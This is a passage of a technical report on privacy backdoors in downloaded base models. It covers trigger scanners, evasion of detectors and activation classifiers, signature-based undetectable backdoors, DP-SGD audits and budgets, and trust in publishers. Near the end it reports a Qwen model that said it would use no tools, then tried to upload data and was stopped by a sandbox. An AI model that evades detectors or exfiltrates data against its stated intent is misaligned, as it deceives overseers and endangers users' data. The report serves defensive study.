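3. **Score each string as a possible trigger.** A real trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it can make the output much more predictable.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate.

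These tests used behavior backdoors, and nobody appears to have published a test on a privacy backdoor. The training details from Zhang and colleagues suggest that their own model would be vulnerable to detection. They computed the loss on every token, including the trigger, which appeared in 4,832 of their roughly 9,800 backdoor training examples. The released model therefore learned to predict the trigger as part of a user's message. A hospital that sampled user messages from the downloaded model might see the trigger within a few tries, before training on any notes.

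A publisher who expected this check could leave the trigger out of the loss, using the same masking that protects the hospital's notes. The model would still learn to respond to the trigger but not to write it. It is an open question whether enough of the trigger would leak anyway, and a small experiment could test this.

The scoring step may also be less reliable. Microsoft says the method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed output, but Zhang and colleagues' trigger leads to different text for each opening word, and to different text again after fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models whose backdoors produced varied insecure code. It also reports that the scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker trained the model to ignore near matches.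 *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an existing way to do this, a backdoor that needs two phrases together, with extra training so that neither works alone.

Sampling works less well when the trigger is a kind of conversation instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) drew 512 samples from a model whose backdoor is triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, and only one was related to the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked that sample second, between two meaningless strings of numbers.

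Other work on recovering triggers has had promising but mixed results. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to get a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger's meaning from the model's internal activity, knowing fully what the backdoor does. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

The hospital could instead try to detect the trigger when someone uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity to distinguish triggered inputs from ordinary ones. It ranked a triggered input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. Such a classifier could help block an attack on the finished model. But a publisher who knows about it could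 train the backdoor to evade it, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that the signal it relies on might then disappear.

### How other detectors fared on behavior backdoors

Sometimes a detector fails even though the attacker has done nothing to avoid it. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in models that browse websites and use software tools. When the trigger appeared, the models sent a user's private information to the attacker. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as a victim would, and the backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time.

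Boisvert and colleagues tested the detector from *Watch the Weights*, which compares a model's activity with the main directions in which its weights have changed. It caught every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on one benchmark and 100% on the other. They blame the data used to define normal activity. On the first benchmark, this data was mostly general examples of tool use, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. The hospital might do better by calibrating on its own notes, but notes from partner hospitals could then set off false alarms.

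*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes a behavior backdoor for image models that, like privacy backdoors, does nothing until the victim fine-tunes the model. The attacker simulates several victims' fine-tuning, chooses a trigger that works on the resulting models, plants it, and then trains the model to stop responding to it. In the main test, on satellite images, the trigger worked 0.01% of the time at release and 87% of the time after the victim had fine-tuned on clean data.

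Two standard detectors that try to reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, flagged none of the five models at release. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five but pointed to the wrong class. Cleaning did little better:

- Removing inactive units before fine-tuning left the trigger working 60% of the time afterwards.
- Distilling the released model with the help of a reference model brought the rate below 4%, but fine-tuning raised it again, to 47% in the worst case.

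The exception was CLIP-Inspector, a detector built for CLIP models. It flagged all five tampered CLIP models, and its repair cut the trigger's success rate to 2.15%, with 95% accuracy on clean images. Jin and colleagues did not train their attack to avoid CLIP-Inspector, so the result shows that the tool can work against a well-hidden backdoor, but not whether it works against a publisher who expects it.

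The attacker also has to guess the victim's task. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers but the victim fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed only 0.04% of answers. A hospital with an unusual use for a model would be harder to attack this way, though medical summarization is an easy guess for anyone who publishes a medical model.

Attackers may not need to know which detector the victim uses. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) varied only how intensely the attacker trains on the poisoned data, and found that backdoors planted with more aggressive or gentler training than usual were significantly harder to detect. This held for methods that reconstruct triggers and for classifiers trained on examples of backdoored models. PEFTGuard is a classifier of the second kind, so its high accuracy on LoRA adapters may not carry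 over to backdoors planted with other training settings.

### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) whether some backdoors are impossible to detect even in principle. They call a backdoor *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means, roughly, that the algorithm's running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. Their results depend on standard cryptographic assumptions.

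| Model | Assumption | What the tester can see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Answers to queries | An undetectable backdoor exists |
| One layer of random cosine features, with a trained final layer | Certain lattice problems are hard | All the weights and the training data | An undetectable backdoor exists |
| Any neural network | None | Not applicable | An equivalent network exists that further training can't change |

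The construction that works for any classifier uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a small circuit that treats part of each input as a signature and checks it against a public key. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the output to whatever the attacker wants. Someone who reads the weights may notice the circuit, but without the private key, no efficient procedure can find an input that triggers it.

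For the random-feature models, the attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers. These contain a hidden pattern, and finding it would require solving the lattice problem. Adding the secret key to any input flips the model's answer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this backdoor could survive further training.

These theorems are about backdoors that make a classifier give wrong answers and are complete when the model is released, not about stealing training data. The method behind the result on further training would even stop a data trap from working, because it makes every gradient zero, and a trap stores a note only if the gradient changes its weights. A base model that couldn't learn would also be useless to the hospital.

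In Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, ordinary fine-tuning puts the notes into the model, and the backdoor only determines which request brings them out. That part doesn't have to change during fine-tuning, so the signature idea could apply to it. If the request had to contain a valid signature, the hospital could query the model for years without finding the backdoor. Nobody appears to have built a privacy backdoor like this, and it would have to keep working after fine-tuning on unknown data.

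A rehearsal is an efficient test, so if a tampered model leaks more than a clean one to anyone who attacks it, as Liu and colleagues' model did, the tampering is detectable by definition. To pass every rehearsal, a backdoor has to release its extra information only to someone who knows a secret, such as a trigger or the one record it targets. The theory allows such backdoors. It also assumes that the tester knows what honest training would have produced, which the hospital usually doesn't.

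A newer result favors defenders, but under narrower conditions. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through labeled examples of what is and isn't a trigger. If a model can learn the rule for what counts as a trigger from a given number of examples, a defender with that many labeled examples can run the same training and get a copy of the rule about as accurate as the attacker's. An attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. In experiments on four language models, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it wasn't.

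The hospital has no labeled triggers when it downloads a model, and Kaneko acknowledges that reading the weights doesn't supply them. The hospital might collect some from its query log after an attack. A publisher can also edit the weights directly or tamper with the random numbers, and the proof doesn't cover either method.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if detection can fail in principle, the hospital might still be able to remove a backdoor it can't see. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without your having to detect them first.

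Their simplest example is a program $P$ that adds numbers, with results that wrap around at some limit $n$, and gets a random 15% of inputs wrong. Instead of asking it for $x + y$ directly, the user picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$P\big(P(x, +, u),\; +,\; P(y, -, u)\big)$$

The $u$ cancels out, so the answer should be the same. Each attempt uses three random-looking sums and goes wrong at most about 39% of the time ($1 - 0.85^3$). Repeating the process with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. An attacker who corrupts the answer to one particular sum gains nothing, because the program never receives that sum.

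This works because addition has a known structure. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees. For the yes-or-no functions, the method produces an entire clean model. The proofs make assumptions only about the task, which the attacker doesn't control, and none about the tampered model.

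Summarizing patient notes has no known structure of this kind. Distillation is the nearest practical equivalent, but it lacks the same proof, and some behavioral backdoors survive it.

### What imperfect checks can still do

A check may be useful even if it only makes attacks harder. Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger made of natural text with one made of random-looking codes, each 100 tokens long. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the natural trigger worked 98.2% of the time and the random one 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's success rate to 59.0%, but lowered the model's success rate on normal tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%. Zhang and colleagues' attacker gave up far less by using a much shorter nonsense phrase, so how much an attacker must give up to avoid a check varies a good deal.

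Evading all the checks described so far may be harder than evading any one of them. A publisher would need a trigger that doesn't resemble a request for training data, looks ordinary in a log, doesn't appear in text the hospital samples from the model, doesn't respond to similar prompts and survives fine-tuning. No published privacy backdoor meets all of these requirements, but no published experiment has tried to build one that does.

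Checks also catch careless attackers. Feng and Tramèr's hand-built traps leave whole matrices at zero, which a short script would find. But nobody has found a privacy backdoor in the wild, so we don't know how many attackers would be careless.

The hospital's one real advantage is that it acts last. Once it has recorded the hash of its download, the publisher can't change that copy, and the hospital can then choose its decoys, probes and training settings at random. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues give an example of why secrecy matters. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the attacker doesn't know how much noise to prepare for.

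Randomness helps less when the publisher can guess the range of choices. Jin and colleagues found that preparing the trigger on one simulated victim was unreliable, but that using about five gave most of the benefit. A publisher can also run a public scanner as often as it likes and release the model only once it passes. A hospital can prevent this by keeping its own test private, but then it can't easily learn from anyone else's.

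Many users check a popular model, and any one who finds a backdoor can warn the others. If 200 users ran independent tests that each had a 2% chance of catching the backdoor, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 98% ($1 - 0.98^{200}$). If all 200 ran the same scanner, the chance would stay close to 2%. This is a reason for users to test in different ways, but other users' tests don't protect a hospital that receives a copy made for it alone.

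### An experiment that could settle it

Most published tests don't let the attacker respond to the detector, and many use few models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a test with 20 language models for each design, half of them clean. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all clean models would still have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on ten of them.

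A better test would be a contest between two teams, run by an independent organizer:

1. The defenders hand over their complete detection software, keeping back only the random choices it will make.
2. The attackers build privacy backdoors into base models and may run the software as often as they like.
3. The organizer mixes these with at least 300 clean models, including honest ones trained on medical text, which are the likeliest to cause false alarms.
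4. The defenders examine every model within a fixed budget.
5. The organizer fine-tunes every model on the same private data, and the attackers extract what they can.

If a detector raised no false alarms on 300 clean models, its true false-alarm rate would very probably be below 1%. To keep the cost down, the models could be as small as the 125-million-parameter one that Wen and colleagues used. The results to report are the share of working backdoors that the defenders caught and how much data the undetected ones leaked.

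If the backdoors that escaped detection leaked about as much as today's do, the hospital shouldn't rely on inspection against a hostile publisher. If attackers could escape detection only by giving up most of the leakage, inspection would deserve much more trust than it gets now, at least for models of that size. Repeating the contest without giving the attackers the software would measure how much keeping it secret helps.

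## How strict the privacy budget must be, and what it costs

DP-SGD works even if no one finds the backdoor, but the hospital still has to choose the privacy budget ε. At ε = 8 the definition alone rules out almost nothing, yet practitioners have often accepted budgets of about that size, arguing that the proven limit describes a worst case that real attacks never approach. Early measurements supported this argument. *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) cites earlier attacks on image models trained at ε = 8 that found only as much leakage as an ε of about 1.6 to 2 would allow.

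Those attacks started from ordinary weights. A hospital that downloads its base model from a stranger can't assume that its weights are ordinary.

### How an audit measures leakage

An *audit* attacks models trained with differential privacy and works out the smallest ε that is consistent with the attacker's success. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's version works like this:

1. Choose a target record and train many models from the same starting weights, half with the target in the data and half without it.
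2. Compute each finished model's loss on the target, and guess from the loss whether the model trained on it.
3. Count the false alarms and the misses.
4. Raise both error rates to the top of their confidence intervals, to allow for luck.
5. Convert the error rates into a lower bound on ε.

The last step can be done in two ways, and they give very different answers. Suppose the attacker has a false-alarm rate of 10% and misses 40% of the true members. By the definition, 60% can be at most $e^{\varepsilon} \times 10\%$ plus a tiny δ, so ε is at least $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. But an auditor who knows that DP-SGD adds bell-curve noise can instead calculate how far apart the two curves must be:

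$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(0.9) - \Phi^{-1}(0.4) \approx 1.53$$

At δ = 0.00001, that corresponds to an ε of about 7.3. Annamalai and De Cristofaro use the second conversion, which suits their experiments because every record is in every batch.

The ε measured in an audit is only a lower bound on the true ε. If it falls far below the guarantee, the audit can't show whether the guarantee is too cautious or the attack is too weak.

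### A tampered model close to the limit

Feng and Tramèr audited DP-SGD with their single-record backdoor. They fine-tuned either the final layer or the last few layers of a small image model on CIFAR-10. The attacker never saw the training steps and could only query the finished model.

The leakage was calculated without training hundreds of models. Whenever the target is in a batch, its clipped gradient pushes the backdoor's weights by a fixed amount in a known direction. Otherwise, only noise moves them. At ε = 8, training took 156 passes of 100 steps each, so a target in the data pushes the weights about 156 times. The noise from all 15,600 steps adds up to a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{15{,}600} \approx 125$ pushes. The bell curves for the weights' total movement with and without the target are therefore centered about 1.25 standard deviations apart.

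The table gives their results for the final layer. The last column applies the bell-curve formula to that distance.

| Guaranteed ε | Passes over the data | Leakage found, as ε | Share of the guarantee | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 27 | 2.2 | 73% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 69 | 3.6 | 72% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 156 | 5.8 | 72% | 14% |

Feng and Tramèr call this nearly tight, which slightly overstates a result of 64% to 73%, but it is far more than earlier audits found. At ε = 8, the attacker would correctly identify about 14% of the records it targeted, compared with 1% by guessing and a limit of about 26%.

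Part of the gap probably exists because the attacker can't watch every training step. The guarantee also covers someone who can, and who can give more weight to the steps where the target seems to have been in the batch. Feng and Tramèr found that the gap narrows as the noise increases.

The calculation assumes that the backdoor stays intact throughout training. An attacker who also supplies the final layer can easily ensure this. If the victim adds a new, randomly initialized one, the model's wrong answer for the target could change during training. Feng and Tramèr roughly estimate the chance of this and then ignore it. The fine-tuned models were also weak, with 36% to 52% accuracy on ten classes.

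They conclude that budgets above 8, like that of a production system described in 2020, are unsafe if the hospital doesn't trust the model's provider. They also point out that proving a better limit for attackers who see only the finished model requires assumptions that rule out backdoors.

### How much the starting weights matter

Annamalai and De Cristofaro made their worst-case weights by training the base model on images similar to the victim's, without adding a hidden unit. The model then already handled ordinary images well, so those images produced small gradients and the target stood out. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, five passes of this training cut the average clipped gradient from 1.00 to 0.51.

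The table lists the measured values of ε. The first two result columns are for training all of a small network, and the last is for training only the final layer of a larger one.

| Guaranteed ε | MNIST, random → prepared weights | CIFAR-10, random → prepared weights | CIFAR-10, final layer only, prepared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 → 0.08 | 0.07 → 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.06 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.18 | 1.62 |
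| 4 | 0.61 → 1.89 | 0.20 → 1.43 | 3.64 |
| 10 | 3.41 → 6.48 | 0.69 → 4.96 | 9.33 |

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10, the prepared weights raised measured leakage sevenfold. An auditor who had tried only random weights would have concluded that leakage was far below the guaranteed limit.

An honest publisher of a medical model would also prepare it this way. Liu and colleagues use much the same method for their accelerated model. A hospital could therefore start from weights like these even if no one intended harm.

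When only the final layer is trained, the starting weights hardly matter. At ε = 10, the measured value was 9.19 with ordinary weights and 9.33 with prepared ones. (The paper's introduction gives 7.69 and 8.30 for what appears to be the same comparison.) The choice of target record mattered more. For these tests, Annamalai and De Cristofaro built an artificial record designed to be conspicuous, and for the whole-network tests they used a blank image. A real patient's note resembles neither, but Feng and Tramèr's backdoor makes the model treat an ordinary record of the attacker's choice as if it were the most conspicuous one possible.

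Smaller datasets leaked more. The measured ε was 4.96 with 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and 6.95 with 1,000. This is a concern for organizations with little data, such as a specialist clinic with a thousand notes.

The low figures at ε = 1 and 2 offer limited reassurance, because 200 models per audit are too few to measure such small effects well. In the final-layer tests, which used 1,000 models, the highest of five results at ε = 1 was 1.37, which is above the guarantee but could be due to chance. The audits also put every record in every batch, which removes the protection that random batches give. Annamalai and De Cristofaro leave open whether an audit can come this close to the guarantee without that simplification.

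### Keeping the training steps secret

The hospital releases only the finished model, so it might hope for more protection than the standard accounting guarantees. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) tested this in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* by letting the attacker choose the gradients directly, without having to find a record that would produce them.

When they inserted the chosen gradient at every step, the measured leakage matched the guarantee, so secrecy added no protection. When they inserted it at every fifth or twenty-fifth step, the measured leakage fell below the guarantee because noise from the steps in between obscured the signal. They then also gave the attacker control over how the model responds to all later training data. With large batches relative to the noise, even a gradient inserted only at the first step leaked as much as the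 guarantee allows. With small batches it leaked less, but the leakage never fell to zero.

This is a problem for the hospital, because DP-SGD relies on large batches for accuracy. However, Cebere and colleagues think a real record probably could not steer all the later gradients as their artificial attacker does. They accept that Feng and Tramèr's backdoor can produce the simpler pattern, a gradient concentrated in nearly the same place throughout training.

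None of these three audits used a language model. The same guarantee holds for language models, but no published audit has yet shown that a tampered one can bring the leakage from a patient's note this close to the limit.

### Three email addresses at ε = 0.05

A privacy budget of 0.05 is so strict that the data should barely affect the model. But Liu and colleagues extracted three email addresses, which seems to show leakage well above that limit.

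The experiment used a δ of $n^{-1.1}$ for $n$ records, or about 0.0005 for 1,000 records. If an address consists of ten random letters and appears in one record, the guarantee gives an attacker at most about a one in 2,000 chance of learning it from the fine-tuning. Three successes would be extremely unlikely, so either the program had a bug or the experiment measured something that the guarantee doesn't cover.

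Repetition is one possible explanation, since the budget applies to each record and not to each address. For an address in 100 records, the simple formula for repeated records gives ε = 5 and a δ above 1, which is no guarantee. Under the tighter bell-curve approximation, ten random letters would have to appear in roughly 250 records before extraction became likely. A busy employee's address might appear that often, but most addresses wouldn't. Fewer repeats would be enough if the surrounding text narrowed the possibilities.

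How Liu and colleagues measured extraction is probably more important. They estimated each address's exposure, the ranking score used for canaries, rather than getting the model to print the address. There are $26^{10}$ strings of ten letters, about 141 trillion, so the highest possible exposure is $\log_2(26^{10}) \approx 47$. They couldn't rank that many strings, so they fitted a curve to the model's perplexity on candidate secrets and estimated the rank from the curve. They counted an address as extracted if its estimated exposure was above 47. An exact exposure can't exceed 47, so the result depends on how well the curve fits at its extreme end.

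Many real addresses also contain names, to which any language model assigns a higher probability than to random letters. A clean base model put through the same fine-tuning exposed no addresses, so general knowledge of names doesn't fully explain the result. But the tampered model had also trained on the same emails with the addresses masked, and may have learned from the surrounding text what kind of name each masked address contained. Differential privacy doesn't limit anything the base model learned before fine-tuning.

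A control run could distinguish between these explanations by fine-tuning the same tampered model on the same emails with the three addresses removed. If the addresses' exposure stayed above 47, the fine-tuning data would not be the source. Liu and colleagues describe no such run, so their result isn't evidence that DP-SGD fails at ε = 0.05.

Their other tests under DP-SGD are more reassuring. With adapters fine-tuned on the Penn Treebank, the attack on the tampered model detected 96.9% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate without differential privacy, but only 0.9% at ε = 1. Liu and colleagues still warn that the protection is imperfect, because the attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 54.8% of the time, versus 52.1% for a clean model. The published percentages are consistent with a test of about 350 members, and chance alone can easily shift this score by two points in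 a test that small.

They also had the models generate text and counted how much of it appeared in the training data. For ten-token passages from the tampered model, the share was 39.4% at ε = 0.05 and 39.0% at ε = 8. Since the share barely changed when the budget grew 160-fold, the matches are probably common phrases that the model would have produced anyway.

### What DP-SGD costs in accuracy and computing

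In the most discouraging test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their tampered Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 math problems with DP-SGD, then measured both the extraction and the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems.

| ε | Average match with a true query | Best match in ten replies | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 50.9% | 83.0% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
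| 50 | 1.2% | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

DP-SGD stopped the extraction at every budget, even at ε = 100, where the formal privacy guarantee has no practical value. It also reduced accuracy by two thirds to nine tenths and raised memory use and training time to about 1.5 times the usual. Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD is far from a practical defense.

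The low match rates may partly reflect the low accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues asked clean models for training queries in their Dolly tests, the replies matched real queries by 12% to 19% on average, because many questions begin alike. A match of about 1% is so much lower that the DP-SGD models may have stopped writing sensible questions. If so, the test is weak evidence of how much a working model would leak. The paper doesn't give the model's accuracy before fine-tuning, which would show whether the model merely learned little under DP-SGD or was damaged by it.

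The training settings may explain the poor result. The paper's usual setup is full fine-tuning in batches of 48. If this test used the same setup, the noise was spread over about eight billion weights and its length was about $\sqrt{8 \times 10^9} \approx 89{,}000$ times $\sigma C$, while 48 clipped gradients add up to at most $48C$. Training can still make progress against such noise, because the noise points in all directions and the useful signal in only a few, but LoRA and much larger batches would have made progress more likely. The test also used only one model, one small dataset and a hard task, and the difference between 1.8% and 2.2% is two problems out of 500.

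Other experiments give a wider range of costs:

| Task | Measure | No differential privacy | Loosest budget | Strictest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | Accuracy | 14.0% | 4.6% (ε = 100) | 1.2% (ε = 4) |
| Penn Treebank, clean GPT-2 with adapters | Perplexity (lower is better) | 30.4 | 66.6 (ε = 2) | 73.6 (ε = 0.05) |
| Penn Treebank, GPT-2 already trained on similar text | Perplexity | 23.2 | 25.5 (ε = 2) | 27.6 (ε = 0.05) |
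| CIFAR-10, final layer only, ordinary weights | Accuracy | Not reported | 91.5% (ε = 10) | 91.3% (ε = 1) |
| CIFAR-10, whole small network, random weights | Accuracy | Not reported | 53.6% (ε = 10) | 46.0% (ε = 1) |

The second and third rows come from Liu and colleagues, and the last two from Annamalai and De Cristofaro. The effect of DP-SGD depends heavily on the base model. It more than doubled the perplexity of the clean GPT-2 but barely hurt Liu and colleagues' tampered version, which had already learned this kind of text.

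The hospital could get the same benefit more safely by taking a base model it has some reason to trust, training it on public medical text without noise, and then fine-tuning it on its own notes with DP-SGD. Training on public text uses none of the privacy budget. At ε = 0.05 the model can hardly have learned anything from the private data, so most of the quality in the third row must have come from the earlier training.

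Recent work on language models, such as Dong's DP-SelFT, is more encouraging than Zhang and colleagues' single test, but not conclusive. None of these results come from summarizing patient notes, so the hospital should measure for itself how much the privacy protection reduces summary quality, starting with public notes.

Checking the leakage also takes a lot of compute. Annamalai and De Cristofaro needed about 16 GPU-hours for an audit on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10, with very small networks. If one private fine-tuning run of a language model takes 24 hours on an A100, an audit that trains 200 models the same way would take 4,800 GPU-hours. Most hospitals will have to rely on the proof and on tests for bugs that need less compute.

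### Choosing a budget

A large ε seems to stop existing extraction attacks. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor recovered almost nothing at ε = 100, but they designed it for ordinary fine-tuning. A publisher who expected DP-SGD could try to build a model that leaks more under it, and no proof rules out that such an attack would succeed at ε = 100.

Feng and Tramèr's result concerns only membership inference. At ε = 8, that attack can succeed often enough to matter, but the privacy guarantee still makes it very hard to recover long, unpredictable text that the attacker doesn't already have. A hospital worried only about extraction of whole notes could justify a budget of 8 if the guarantee covers all of a patient's notes together. If membership itself is sensitive, as with notes from an HIV clinic, 8 is too loose for a base model from an unknown publisher.

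The measured performance losses also weaken the case for a loose budget. In the two tasks with a non-private baseline and an ordinary or poorly chosen setup, most of the loss came from using DP-SGD at all. The clean GPT-2's perplexity rose from 30.4 without differential privacy to 66.6 at ε = 2 and 68.6 at ε = 1. In the final-layer image test, lowering ε from 10 to 1 reduced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The exception is the small network trained from random weights, which lost 7.6 points.

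A hospital that has already accepted the drawbacks of DP-SGD should try ε = 1 or 2 for each patient before settling for 8. At those budgets, the bell-curve limit on the detection rate is about 2% to 3.4%, even if the publisher built the model for this attack. If the summaries are too poor, adding public training text and using larger batches are better than loosening the budget, because neither weakens the guarantee.

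## How much trust in the publisher remains

If a hospital trains with DP-SGD at ε = 1 for each patient, even a hostile publisher can learn very little from any one patient's records. Many organizations will choose a larger ε, or ordinary training, because they can't accept the loss of quality. Their risk depends largely on how likely it is that someone tampered with the base model before release, and on what evidence the publisher can offer to rule that out.

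### The case for trusting an established publisher

A large company that publishes base models usually sells other products too, and news that one of its models had leaked patient notes would hurt sales of all of them. Stealing the data would also be awkward, because the publisher would have to find out who fine-tuned its model, get permission to query the result, and send queries that the victim may be logging. Many fine-tuned models are used only inside the organization that made them. Nearly three years after the first papers on privacy backdoors, nobody has caught an established publisher planting one.

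Official advice gives this view some support. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) calls using reputable providers a simple yet effective way to reduce the risk of tampering, in guidance issued with agencies from seven other countries and last revised in March 2026. It adds that some risk remains and that organizations should treat everything from the web as untrusted.

The publisher's need for access to a fine-tuned model is a weaker obstacle than it seems, because the attack by Wen and colleagues only requires querying the model. A popular base model may also have thousands of fine-tuned versions, so the publisher can attack those it can query and ignore the rest.

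Concern for its reputation deters a publisher only if it expects someone to notice the tampering. Wen and colleagues' tampering barely changed how well their models worked, so a victim would have little reason to look for it. Even if patient details turned up outside the hospital, the hospital would struggle to trace them to the publisher, because untampered models and careless employees also leak data.

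### Staff, intruders and governments

Even if the company is honest, an employee or intruder with access to the weights could tamper with the model before the release team signs the files, and the tampered version would then carry a valid signature. Tampering with CLIP took 1,000 training steps on batches of 128 examples, which is tiny compared with the training of a large model.

A government might also order a publisher to plant a backdoor and forbid it to tell anyone. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the developers of Chinese models increasingly answer to Beijing. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organizations to assist state intelligence work. In the US, too, a court ordered Apple in 2016 to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped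 the case after unlocking the phone another way.

Unlike a company, an intelligence agency doesn't have to sell what it learns, and it may care about a single ministry or defense contractor. It may also be able to steal the fine-tuned model by ordinary hacking, which would give it the white-box access that data traps need.

Trust in a publisher or hub is also not permanent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to consider who owns a supplier, since control can change over time, as with Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face.

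### The record of real cases

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case outside research of a base model with weights altered to leak fine-tuning data. No search for such cases can be exhaustive, but the reporting on Chinese models, which have attracted the most suspicion, points the same way. US officials fear that these models contain hidden backdoors for stealing users' information, and Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that no solid evidence has ever established this. Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (2026) summarizes an article by Rest of World that came to the same conclusion about backdoors of any kind. The security company HiddenLayer examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoor specific to its country of origin, according to Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights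 Models a Hidden Security Risk?*

In the closest recent case, a model tried to send data out by itself. The AI company Cohere reported in October 2026 that it had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a detection rule, and that the model had instead tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud service. The model had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. Cohere's sandbox blocked the connection.

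The security company Check Point then replayed the moment 64 times, starting each replay from the unfinished command, just before the destination (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the model filled in 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, which counts against a built-in plan to send data to one place. But every replay began after the model had decided to use a tool, so the test couldn't measure how often it would attempt an upload. Wes concludes that the evidence supports a finding of unsafe action but doesn't prove a backdoor.

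*Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder's programs were 19% more likely to be hackable when the prompt described the customer as a US defense contractor. That matters to anyone who uses the model to write software, but it doesn't show that the model leaks its fine-tuning data. A difference like this could also come from patterns in the training text without anyone intending it.

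Outsiders couldn't settle what caused the Qwen upload, even with a blocked connection and a recorded command as evidence. A privacy backdoor would be harder to spot and attribute because it makes no connection and runs no command.

How reassuring the clean record is depends on how likely anyone was to find a backdoor. Suppose the hospital begins with a 1% suspicion that a model contains one, and that existing checks would have exposed it 10% of the time. Hearing that nobody has found one should lower the suspicion to

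$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99} \approx 0.9\%$$

If the checks would have exposed it 90% of the time, the same news would lower the suspicion to 0.1%. The true detection rate is unknown but probably much closer to 10%, since scans of model hubs don't examine what the weights do.

### Evidence that could replace trust

A publisher could offer several kinds of evidence about how it made a model. Each would leave the hospital trusting someone.

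| Evidence | What it would prove | What the hospital still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public data and code, and a successful repeat of the training | The published recipe produces these weights | Whoever repeated the training, and the recipe itself |
| A signed record of each stage | The publisher gave this account and nobody has altered it since | The publisher's account |
| Training inside attested hardware | This program, run on this data, produced these weights | The chip maker, the program and the data |
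| An ancestry test | The model descends from a particular earlier model | The ancestor, and everyone who changed the model afterwards |

The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes *reproducible builds*, in which a developer releases a model's components with instructions, and users build the model themselves and compare checksums. For a large language model, users would have to repeat the training, which would cost about as much as the original. The checksums would probably differ even if the publisher were honest, because chips working in parallel add numbers in a varying order and the rounding differences accumulate.

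A version that needs less computation would use *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved during training. An auditor starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and checks whether the result is close enough. If the run has 1,000 such segments and one was tampered with, an auditor who repeats 50 at random has a 5% chance of including it. The auditor should always include the last segment, since the easiest way to tamper is to add something at the end. Hand-built data traps would be especially easy to detect, because no step of the published training would produce them. One independent group could do this work for every user of the model.

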